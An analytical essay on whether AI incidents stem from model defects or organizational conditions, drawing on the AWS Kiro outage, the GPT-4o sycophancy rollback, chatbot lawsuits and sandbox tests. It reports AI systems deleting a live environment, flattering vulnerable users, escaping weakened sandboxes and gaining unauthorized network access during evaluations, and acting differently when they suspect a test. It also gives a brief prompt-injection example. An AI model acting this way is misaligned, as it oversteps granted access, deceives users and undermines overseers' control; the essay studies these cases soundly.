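# Technical and sociotechnical explanations of AI incidents

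## AI incidents and two ways of explaining them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to actual harm or, on broader definitions, near harm. The AI Incident Database's *About* page gives as examples a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that causes a market "flash crash", and a facial recognition system that leads to an innocent person's arrest. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a 2024 report by Perset and Aranda for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), still called "AI incident" an emerging term.

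Explanations of AI incidents tend to be either technical or sociotechnical. A technical explanation traces an incident mainly to a defect in the model (the trained component that turns inputs into outputs) or in the software immediately around it. A sociotechnical explanation traces it to how the technology interacts with people, organizations, incentives and institutions. An engineering team that accepts the technical explanation will probably retrain the model or patch the software, whereas one that accepts the sociotechnical explanation is more likely to rewrite the rules for using the system.

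### One outage, two accounts

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage in Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending. The outage affected one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times first reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's article on that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon coding tool that can act on a user's behalf, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that this outage and another were "small but entirely foreseeable".

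Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. In cloud computing, a role is a set of permissions that determines what a person or program may change. The company wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder reports that Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

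Amazon and the newspaper disagree about less than their tone suggests. Amazon did not deny in its post that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's own sources described loose permissions. They said AWS gave its AI tools the same access as the engineers running them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. The sharpest factual dispute is over whether the other outage hit AWS. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere within Amazon. Outsiders cannot check the December sequence of events because AWS never made its internal report public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

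Both accounts can be true of the same events. An engineer had more access than anyone intended. Kiro used that access to delete something that a live service needed, and nobody else had to approve what it did. Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up that day if Kiro had chosen a milder fix, and the deletion would probably have failed if the role had been narrower.

The two explanations still recommend different repairs. To correct Kiro's choice, Amazon would train and test the tool to prefer reversible fixes, or make it stop before deleting anything live. That repair would apply wherever the tool is used, which matters because AWS sells such tools to its own customers, some of whom surely have badly set permissions too. To correct the role, AWS would narrow its permissions and have a colleague check the change. This would protect Cost Explorer against every other tool and against a tired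 human, but it would not help a company that runs Kiro somewhere else. The safeguards Amazon announced were of this second, organizational kind.

### Model, system, developer, deployer

Amazon's statement that the cause was "not AI" depends on what counts as the AI. A model is the trained component, while an AI system also includes the model's interface, tools, permissions, safeguards and operating procedures. Kiro is a system in this sense. European Commission guidance takes a similar approach to AI agents, which typically contain at least a general-purpose model and count as systems because they usually have some form of interface.

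Definitions differ on how much of an AI system's surroundings counts as part of the system. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses a broader definition, which can include human operators and organizational workflows. Under that definition, the misconfigured role could be part of the AI system that failed, whereas Amazon places it outside. Two people could therefore agree on everything that happened in the December outage and still disagree about whether "the AI" caused it.

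It is more useful to ask whether the model has a defect. A model defect is a property that falls short of a stated or reasonable standard and stays with the model from one use to another. A tendency to choose drastic fixes would carry over in this way, unlike a role in an AWS account. The bad result alone does not settle whether Kiro's choice revealed such a defect, because deleting and rebuilding an environment is an ordinary remedy when nobody depends on it.

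The developer is the organization that trains the model, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. European law, in the text reproduced by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, uses the slightly different terms "provider" and "deployer". A provider can also be a firm that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, and the term doesn't cover personal, non-professional use. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), which records the Kiro outage, lists AWS as both developer and deployer.

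The dispute between technical and sociotechnical explanations arose even though one company was both developer and deployer, so it is more than a quarrel between two companies. Technical and organizational factors can matter in either role. A developer is an organization with deadlines and budgets, and a defect may have reached the public because testing was hurried. A deployer can often fix an organizational weakness with a few lines of code that refuse certain commands.

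### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a nonprofit, has the loosest of the three definitions in common use. It covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". Atherton and McGregor explain that word with a but-for test. A system is implicated if much the same harm would not have been likely without what the system did, failed to do or had been given the power to do. The system need not be the sole or main cause, and the label does not imply a proven defect or unlawful conduct.

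Amazon's remark that any tool could have produced the same problem does not undermine this test, which depends on what would have happened in this incident rather than what could happen in others.

The OECD definition of an AI incident, which Perset and Aranda drafted, covers events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The listed harms are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Use includes misuse, so an incident can occur without a malfunction. Near misses count instead as "AI hazards", a category that expressly includes elements of a system's design, training and operating context as well as models.

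The AI Act is narrower still. It defines only "serious incident", not "incident", as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. A serious incident must involve a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A 13-hour outage of a spending dashboard would be unlikely to qualify. Serious incidents trigger a legal duty to report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. In draft guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tied that duty to high-risk systems, with a separate rule for the most capable general-purpose models.

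It is debatable whether the Kiro outage meets even the loosest definition. Under the editors' guide, there is a presumption against including routine downtime without meaningful downstream effects, and a data exposure is excluded if it results from conventional access controls and no AI component caused it. The database nevertheless includes the outage, in a cautiously worded record that describes Kiro as "reportedly implicated" and notes that Amazon disputes the account. Software also assigned the record a label naming AI as the main cause. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the harm directly to the system's "malfunction". Software wrote that text too, and the OECD warns readers not to take it as its official view. The entry also describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", which is hard to reconcile with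 the report that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes. Neither label is evidence about what happened at AWS, but counts of incidents by cause are based on such labels.

### Proximate causes, contributing factors and root causes

The proximate cause of an incident is the event or condition closest to the harm in the causal sequence, which doesn't imply that it is the most important cause. In the Kiro outage, the proximate cause was the deletion. A contributing factor is a condition that made the harm possible, more likely or worse but was not enough to produce it alone. The broad access role and the missing second approval were both contributing factors. Kiro's choice was also one, because it could not have had any effect without that access.

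"Root cause" is the least precise of the three terms. Investigators generally use it for a condition further back in the chain of causes whose correction would have prevented the incident and would prevent similar ones. They have to judge how far back to go and which incidents count as similar, because the facts of the case don't settle either question. Someone studying the Kiro outage could stop at the misconfigured role, at the practice of giving an AI tool whatever access its operator has, or at AWS's reasons for that practice.

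*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes six categories for the link between an AI system and an incident. "Direct cause" means that the system was the primary reason for the incident, through a malfunction or an erroneous output, which is a stronger claim than that it was the proximate, or last, cause. "Contributing factor" means that the system played a secondary role. "Human error" covers operator error, including incorrect configuration and inadequate monitoring. The other three categories are failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, and failure to comply with the law. Reporters can select more than one category, so a report on Kiro could name both a direct cause and an operator error.

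A later dispute at Amazon shows that whether an incident is attributed to AI can depend on what counts as its cause. In March 2026 Amazon's retail website suffered four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. According to a Financial Times report summarized in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems had let a user error spread further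 than it should have.

That chain has at least four links: the outdated wiki, the tool's inference, the engineer's reliance on it, and the systems that failed to contain the mistake. Amazon called only the last of these a cause. That usage is defensible if a cause is whatever should have stopped the error. But the bad advice was very probably also a cause under the but-for test, which asks whether the incident would have happened without it, so "unrelated" is too strong.

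### Weak and strong forms

Each explanation has a weak form, that one kind of factor matters, and a strong form, that it matters more than the others. In the strong form, "matters more" can mean that the factor contributes more to causing incidents or that acting on it does more good.

| | Technical explanation | Sociotechnical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Model defects contribute to some incidents, and correcting them would prevent some. | The way organizations build, deploy and supervise AI contributes to some incidents, and changing it would prevent some. |
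| Strong, about causes | Model defects are the main cause of most incidents. | Organizational and institutional conditions are the main cause of most incidents. |
| Strong, about action | A given effort prevents most harm when it goes into the model. | A given effort prevents most harm when it goes into the organizations and rules around the model. |

The weak forms of the two explanations are compatible, since a single incident with a faulty model and a careless deployer would make both true. Few people on either side deny that such incidents exist.

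If an incident has at most one main cause, the strong claims about causes cannot both be true, because model defects and organizational conditions cannot each be the main cause of more than half of all incidents. Both claims may be false, for example if model defects are the main cause in 40 percent of incidents, organizational conditions are the main cause in 35 percent, and no single factor outweighs the others in the rest. The strong claims about action also conflict, because the same hour of work or the same dollar cannot do the most good in two places unless they are exactly tied.

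Views from different rows do not conflict in this way. Someone may hold that model defects cause most incidents but that deployers should act first, because nobody knows how to remove a certain defect reliably, while narrowing a system's role takes an afternoon. It is equally consistent to hold that organizational pressure causes most incidents but that one change to a model used by thousands of companies might prevent more of them than thousands of separate reforms. Evidence about causes supports a conclusion about what to do only when combined with a premise about how much effort or money each repair takes and how widely it applies.

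Both strong claims can also be made to seem true by the choice of definitions, which proves nothing. A model's output often comes late in the sequence of events, so anyone who treats the proximate cause as the main one will find technical failures in most records. If an organization's mere presence counts as a sociotechnical failure, every record will contain one, because every deployed system has some organization behind it. Either side needs a way to weigh causes against each other before its claim has any substance.

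### Cause, blame and repair

People arguing about AI incidents often conflate three questions: what caused the harm, who is to blame, and what should change. Each requires different evidence. Identifying a cause requires evidence of what would have happened without it. Assigning blame requires a standard of conduct and a person or organization that could have met it. Deciding what to change requires estimates of how much each measure would cost and how many future incidents it would prevent.

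Amazon attributed the incident to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. The misconfigured role helps explain how the incident happened, while "user error" also assigns blame, though it is unclear to whom. The engineer working under the role had more access than expected, but the person who uses a role is often not the person who set it up. Critics of automated systems have long complained that companies shift blame onto users, and Amazon's wording raises that suspicion without proving it.

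The Decoder reasoned in the other direction, from the repair to the cause. It found the claim of simple user error hard to reconcile with AWS introducing its safeguards only after the outage. But a company can add a check against errors for which it still holds individuals responsible, just as road authorities put up guard rails because drivers make mistakes. The new peer review does suggest that AWS thought a second reviewer would help. That makes the earlier lack of one a plausible contributing factor, but it doesn't settle who was to blame.

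The causes of an incident, the party to blame and the most effective change differ most clearly when someone misuses a tool on purpose. Atherton and McGregor describe a bank employee who steps in as a victim is about to transfer money to a scammer using a cloned voice. The cloning tool may have worked exactly as its developer designed it, but it is still one of the causes because the victim probably would not have believed the call without it. The scammer is to blame, but the most effective change might be at the bank, even though the bank did nothing wrong.

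## What counts as a defect in a general-purpose model

Many people would call a voice-cloning tool defective if it copies a stranger's voice for anyone who asks, even though its developer built it to do that. They and the developer are applying different standards, and nobody has settled which one applies to a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. The choice affects the dispute between technical and sociotechnical explanations, because most incidents involve a model defect under a strict standard and very few do under a lax one.

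### Fault, error and failure

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish faults, errors and failures. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Suppose a programmer mistypes a conversion factor in a pharmacy's dosing software. The mistyped factor is a fault, and it can have no effect for years. When a pharmacist enters a weight in pounds, the software stores a wrong dose, which is an error. The software fails if the wrong dose appears on the screen, but not if a later calculation overwrites it first.

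The chain repeats from one level to the next, because the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. In the Kiro outage at Amazon, the deletion was a failure of Kiro if the tool should have chosen a milder fix, and it was a fault for Cost Explorer. The misconfigured role is what Avižienis and colleagues call a configuration fault. They even allow for faults that arise because an entire organization lacked the competence for a job. Their vocabulary can therefore express both explanations of the outage without favoring either. Naming a fault is always a judgment, because they define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error.

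Avižienis and colleagues define correct service as service that carries out the system's function, which is what people intend the system to do. The written specification only describes that function, so software that meets its specification but does something unacceptable has still failed. Such a failure reveals a "specification fault". They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

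This concession matters little for dosing software, because the programmer and the pharmacist would agree on what the software is for. A general-purpose model has no such fixed purpose. The user supplies the task with each request, and the developer cannot list all the tasks in advance. The developer, the deployer and the user may also intend different things. Even when they agree on the task, there may be no single correct output, as when a user asks for comments on a poem.

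Faults are also harder to locate. A model rarely contains anything like a mistyped conversion factor, because its behavior comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together. Investigators mostly have to infer the fault from the failures, and they can't recognize a failure without a standard of correct behavior.

### The developer's own specification

One possible standard for identifying defects is the developer's published description of how the model should behave. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024 and revised it on October 29, 2026. The new version rests on five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A "chain of command" determines whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, the developers who build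 on its models, and users disagree. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company made the change because models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company rewrote in January 2026, has a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise relies on the model's judgment. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

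Under this specification standard, a defect is a lasting tendency to depart from the published document. Outsiders can apply the standard, which is its great advantage. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise says that anyone who can look up what the company intended can distinguish a bug from a feature. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Spec. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

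If every departure is a defect, all six OpenAI models were defective, but we would learn little from that about how dangerous they were. In one prompt, a user asks for three haikus from a bot that may answer only with a single haiku. A model that writes three fails the test, just as it would by giving dangerous advice. Guo and Wolfe caution that they did not weight the scores by importance and that the prompts are mostly simple. The prompts also exclude cases in which a model uses tools, so they would not reveal a tendency to delete things that a live service needs.

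A more serious problem is that the developer controls the standard. OpenAI treats it as a serious bug when training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, but it may fix the bug by changing either the model or the Spec. The Spec changes often, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision in August. According to Mowshowitz, the October version demoted the control of side effects from a rule that nobody outside OpenAI could override to a default that users can explicitly set aside. Whether a needless deletion departs from the Spec may now depend on what the user said beforehand. A developer that promises little will also have few defects by this standard, which seems unfair to one that promises more.

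OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models, so a model's failure to meet it is not exactly a broken promise. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write a model spec, so there is not much to check the document itself against. Anthropic's constitution presents a further difficulty because two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer showed good judgment.

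A departure from a specification is still good evidence of a defect, because the developer has accepted that the model should meet it. Compliance is much weaker evidence that a model has no defect, because the specification itself may be flawed.

### Expectations, safer designs and comparable models

Under an expectations standard, a model is defective if it is less safe or reliable than users may reasonably expect. The developer's written rules matter less. A homework helper that encourages a child to self-harm is defective whether or not those rules forbid it. But expectations are unstable because the technology changes every few months. Advertising raises them, and a notice that the model "can make mistakes" lowers them. If such a notice always lowered what users may reasonably expect, a developer could avoid any finding of defect by adding one. The standard is also hard to apply to people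 who never use the model, such as someone who hears a cloned voice on the phone.

Under an alternative-design standard, a model is defective if the developer could have built a safer one with acceptable trade-offs. A critic therefore has to name a specific change that would have made the model safer. Engineers can sometimes test this claim by training a variant and running both versions on the same prompts. But changing one behavior of a general-purpose model tends to affect others. For example, training it to refuse more dangerous requests may make it refuse harmless ones too. The standard also would not count a dangerous weakness as a defect if nobody knew how to fix it, even if it would have been sensible not to release the model.

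The safer design is also often outside the model, such as a filter on outputs, a confirmation step or, in Kiro's case, a narrower role. Proving that a safer design existed may therefore show that the AI system is defective without showing whether the model is.

Under a peer standard, a model is defective if it behaves markedly worse than comparable models of the same period. This is the easiest standard to measure, and Guo and Wolfe consider their scores more informative for comparing models than as absolute numbers. But a flaw that every model shares would not count as a defect. The American judge Learned Hand made a similar point in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, writing that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt available precautions. The standard can also be too harsh, because one outstanding new model could make all its competitors defective.

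### Five hard cases

The standards agree on easy cases, such as a model that gives instructions for building a bomb. They come apart on harder ones.

| Behavior | Specification | Expectations | Alternative design | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare false statement | Defect if the model shows unwarranted confidence | Depends on the stakes and the presentation | Defect if an affordable check would have caught it | Defect if others err less |
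| Flattery that users prefer | Defect under OpenAI's Spec | Unclear | Defect if a franker version was feasible | Defect if others flatter less |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a document | Defect | Probably a defect | Often a defect in the system | Defect if others resist better |
| Faithful answer to a malicious request | Defect only for prohibited content | Depends on whose expectations count | Depends on the cost to honest users | Defect if others refuse |
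| Accurate prediction of an unjust pattern | Usually no defect | Depends on whose expectations count | Usually a matter of use | Usually no defect |

A model might give a wrong medication dose once in 10,000 answers. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) listed incorrect dosages among "execution errors" and named expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the damage. Avižienis and colleagues would call each wrong dose a failure, but they consider a system dependable as long as its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. On that view, the defect, if there is one, lies in the error rate. Demanding perfection can also be a mistake. Avižienis and colleagues class unjustifiably high requirements as faults in a specification, and cite a US air traffic control project that initially limited complete outages to 3 seconds a year but allowed 5 minutes under a later contract.

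Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the use. One error in 10,000 answers is excellent for a pub quiz, but a hospital that acted on 20,000 dosing answers a week without checking them would expect two wrong doses every week. Assuming similar questions, the model's error rate is the same in both settings, but whether that rate is acceptable depends partly on the hospital's decision to skip the check. This is a problem for any definition of a model defect that ignores deployment.

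When a model flatters users, what they like can differ from what they may reasonably expect. OpenAI's October Spec keeps objectivity as a default, and Newsroom America reports that the model should not adopt a slant merely because the user seems to want to hear it. A user who rates flattering answers highly appears to be well served, but would probably expect something else from a trusted adviser, and that seems the better test of what is reasonable to expect. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, a safer design plainly existed, since the company could go back to the previous version. The peer standard is least useful here, because if every developer trains on user ratings, all their models may flatter users.

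In a prompt injection attack, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page telling any AI that reads it to forward the user's files. Under the 2025 Spec, quoted text and tool outputs carry no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it, so a model that obeys the page departs from the Spec. Avižienis and colleagues would call this weakness a vulnerability, an internal fault that allows an external fault to do harm. The model can therefore be faulty even when an attacker is to blame. But if no developer can train the weakness out completely, the best available design is to deny the model access to files it doesn't need, which is often the deployer's decision.

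When a request is malicious, the problem is that the model complies. The Spec requires refusal in certain categories and otherwise favors helping. Many harmful requests look innocent. For example, a letter in the style of a bank could be meant for staff training or for fraud. OpenAI points out that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the conversation, which usually doesn't include the user's intent or any outside safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the October Spec lists harmful instructions separately from "failures originating with GPT". That is a reasonable way to sort risks, but it means the developer decides where to draw the line between defect and misuse. A fraud victim might draw it elsewhere, especially if other companies' models refuse the same request.

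Accurate predictions are the hardest case for a technical explanation. Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate who will repay, and past discrimination has left one group with smaller savings. The model correctly predicts more defaults in that group. Making the model less accurate could hide this pattern from people who want to measure or correct it. If the lender then turns these applicants away, the wrong seems to lie in that decision. A defender of the technical explanation can reply that a system sold for lending has a narrower function that includes treating applicants lawfully, so a prediction that leads to unlawful refusals is a failure of that system. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the model having a fixed function, which a general-purpose model lacks until someone deploys it.

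### Legal tests for a defective product

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, often without proof of carelessness, so courts have long had to decide what counts as a defect. In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. An influential summary, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), distinguishes manufacturing, design and warning defects.

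A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took every possible care. The standard example is one bad bottle in a good batch. The idea fits models awkwardly because all copies of a model are normally identical. A plaintiff could argue that a published specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is the intended design and that a bad answer departs from it. OpenAI could reply that its Spec describes a goal rather than a design.

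A product has a design defect under the *Restatement* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that design makes the product not reasonably safe. Some states are more generous to plaintiffs. In California, a plaintiff can show either that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect or that its design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's highest court reaffirmed the consumer-expectations test in 2015. A warning defect exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A general notice that a model can make mistakes might be enough warning about a wrong date in an essay, but it would hardly prepare a parent for a chatbot that discusses suicide with a child.

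In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. What people are entitled to expect depends on what the public may rightly demand, not on what a particular user believed. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the needs of the product's intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective, which rules out the strictest form of the peer standard.

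The directive also addresses how hard it is to find a fault inside a model. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, or if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proving one excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The claimant doesn't have to describe a better way to train the model.

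### Garcia and Raine

Lawsuits over chatbots are now common. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints against OpenAI by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) reports that three suits filed in San Francisco that month include product liability and negligence claims. Two older cases show what plaintiffs in such suits claim is the defect.

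Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the company's app, Character.AI. Garcia alleged that the app was defective in its design and warnings. She said its characters passed themselves off as real people, held sexual conversations with a minor and drew him into dependence, and that the app lacked adequate protections for children. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, before it had decided whether the app was defective.

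In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege design defects in ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, and a failure to warn. They allege that its memory, displays of empathy and constant agreement fostered dependence. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm but nothing stopped the conversations, and that the company cut safety testing short to release GPT-4o sooner. OpenAI denied liability in November 2025, arguing that the son had broken its terms of use and evaded safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The case was still open in early 2026.

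The complaint in *Raine* alleges that the Model Spec required refusals of requests about self-harm but also told the model to assume good intentions and not to ask users to clarify their intent. If so, a model that followed the Spec perfectly could still have failed the boy because of what Avižienis and colleagues call a specification fault. Among the other alleged failures, constant agreement could be a model defect, but unanswered warnings from monitoring software are a weakness of the surrounding system, and shortened testing is a decision by managers. A jury could find ChatGPT defective as a product without deciding whether the model was defective.

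## The case for model defects as the main cause

Supporters of the technical explanation have to show that the model itself, and not just the product around it, is usually at fault. Part of their case comes from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which argued that debates about AI ethics focus on using systems fairly and wrongly assume that deployed AI works, when many of those systems could not do their job at all.

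According to Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Raji and colleagues based their categories of failure on 283 reported incidents. Some of the categories, such as engineering mistakes, fit the technical explanation well, but others, such as selling a system for an impossible task or exaggerating its abilities, fit it badly because they describe people's conduct. Supporters of the technical explanation mainly take from Raji and colleagues' paper the idea that investigators should ask whether a system works before they ask how anyone used it.

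Their argument has three premises:

1. In many incidents, a different model in the same setting would have done no harm.
2. The same failure recurs across unrelated deployers, which points to what they share, namely the model.
3. A repair at the source reaches every deployment.

Therefore, the model is the main cause of AI incidents and the best place to act. Premises 1 and 2 are meant to support the claim about causes, and premise 3 the claim about where to act.

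### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering update to GPT-4o is the clearest support for premise 1. In the later stages of training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had written that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

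OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, credited to Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT provided. On Sunday night OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

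This is close to an experiment, because the app, the company and the users stayed much the same while the model changed twice, and the behavior appeared with the first change and disappeared with the second. But the restored version was not necessarily harmless. The son in *Raine* died on April 11, two weeks before the update, so if ChatGPT agreed with him as constantly as his parents allege, an earlier version did so.

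The best objection to blaming the model comes from OpenAI's own account. Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. No launch test measured flattery, but the other tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these favorable results more weight than the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". If it had listened to the testers, the same model would not have flattered the public. By the but-for test, the release decision was therefore a cause as well as the model.

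A defender of the technical explanation can reply that the review process was not new. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, presumably under similar reviews, so the review process cannot explain why the problem appeared in April 2025. This argument is good on timing but weaker on whether the defect mattered more than the review, because a review that doesn't test for flattery won't catch a flattering model, and OpenAI may just have been lucky with the earlier updates.

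### Different models in the same setting

Developers can also compare models on purpose. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes tests that Anthropic ran for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain what a model does. The earlier Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

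If Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 faced the same scenarios, the older model went outside the sandbox and the newer one did not in at least 35.9 percent of them. Those scenarios account for at least 92 percent of the older model's violations, so the comparison measures premise 1 very directly.

But these results come from tests in which nobody was harmed and Anthropic had itself weakened the sandbox. The share of test scenarios in which a model did this doesn't show how often it would do so at work. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. Some of the improvement could come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

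Evidence also comes from four real incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In July Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, which is a sociotechnical explanation. After a longer investigation, it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence around them in a biased way. In a simulation modeled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

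The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found something similar in its testing that July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models worked on their own with internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models took no such actions in a total of 44 runs. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. One agent left instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not fully independent and the difference between the models may be less certain than it appears.

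Both organizations could have prevented these events without a different model. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. AISI acknowledges that its own choices, including open internet access, partly enabled what happened. Anthropic responds that secure infrastructure is only one layer of defense and that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail. This is a sound principle for designing models, but it does little to establish which cause mattered more, since a security engineer could equally say that the sandbox should hold when the model fails.

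All these comparisons also come from settings where a safeguard was weak or missing. If the sandbox had been sound, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would probably have looked much more alike. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for such settings, but the size of the difference between two models partly depends on how much the setting lets them do.

### Invented citations and shared errors

The best-known example of the same failure recurring among unrelated people comes from the courts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of cases in which courts dealt with material invented by AI, which passed 500 entries in 2025. The cases involve large firms, lawyers working alone and people representing themselves,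 in many countries. It is unlikely that so many separate offices developed the same weakness within three years for unrelated reasons.

But the lawyers in these cases did not all use the same model. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), for example, the lawyers used Google's Gemini and two specialized legal research tools. If a technical factor explains the whole pattern, models from different developers must share it.

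Different language models appear to share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models that picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

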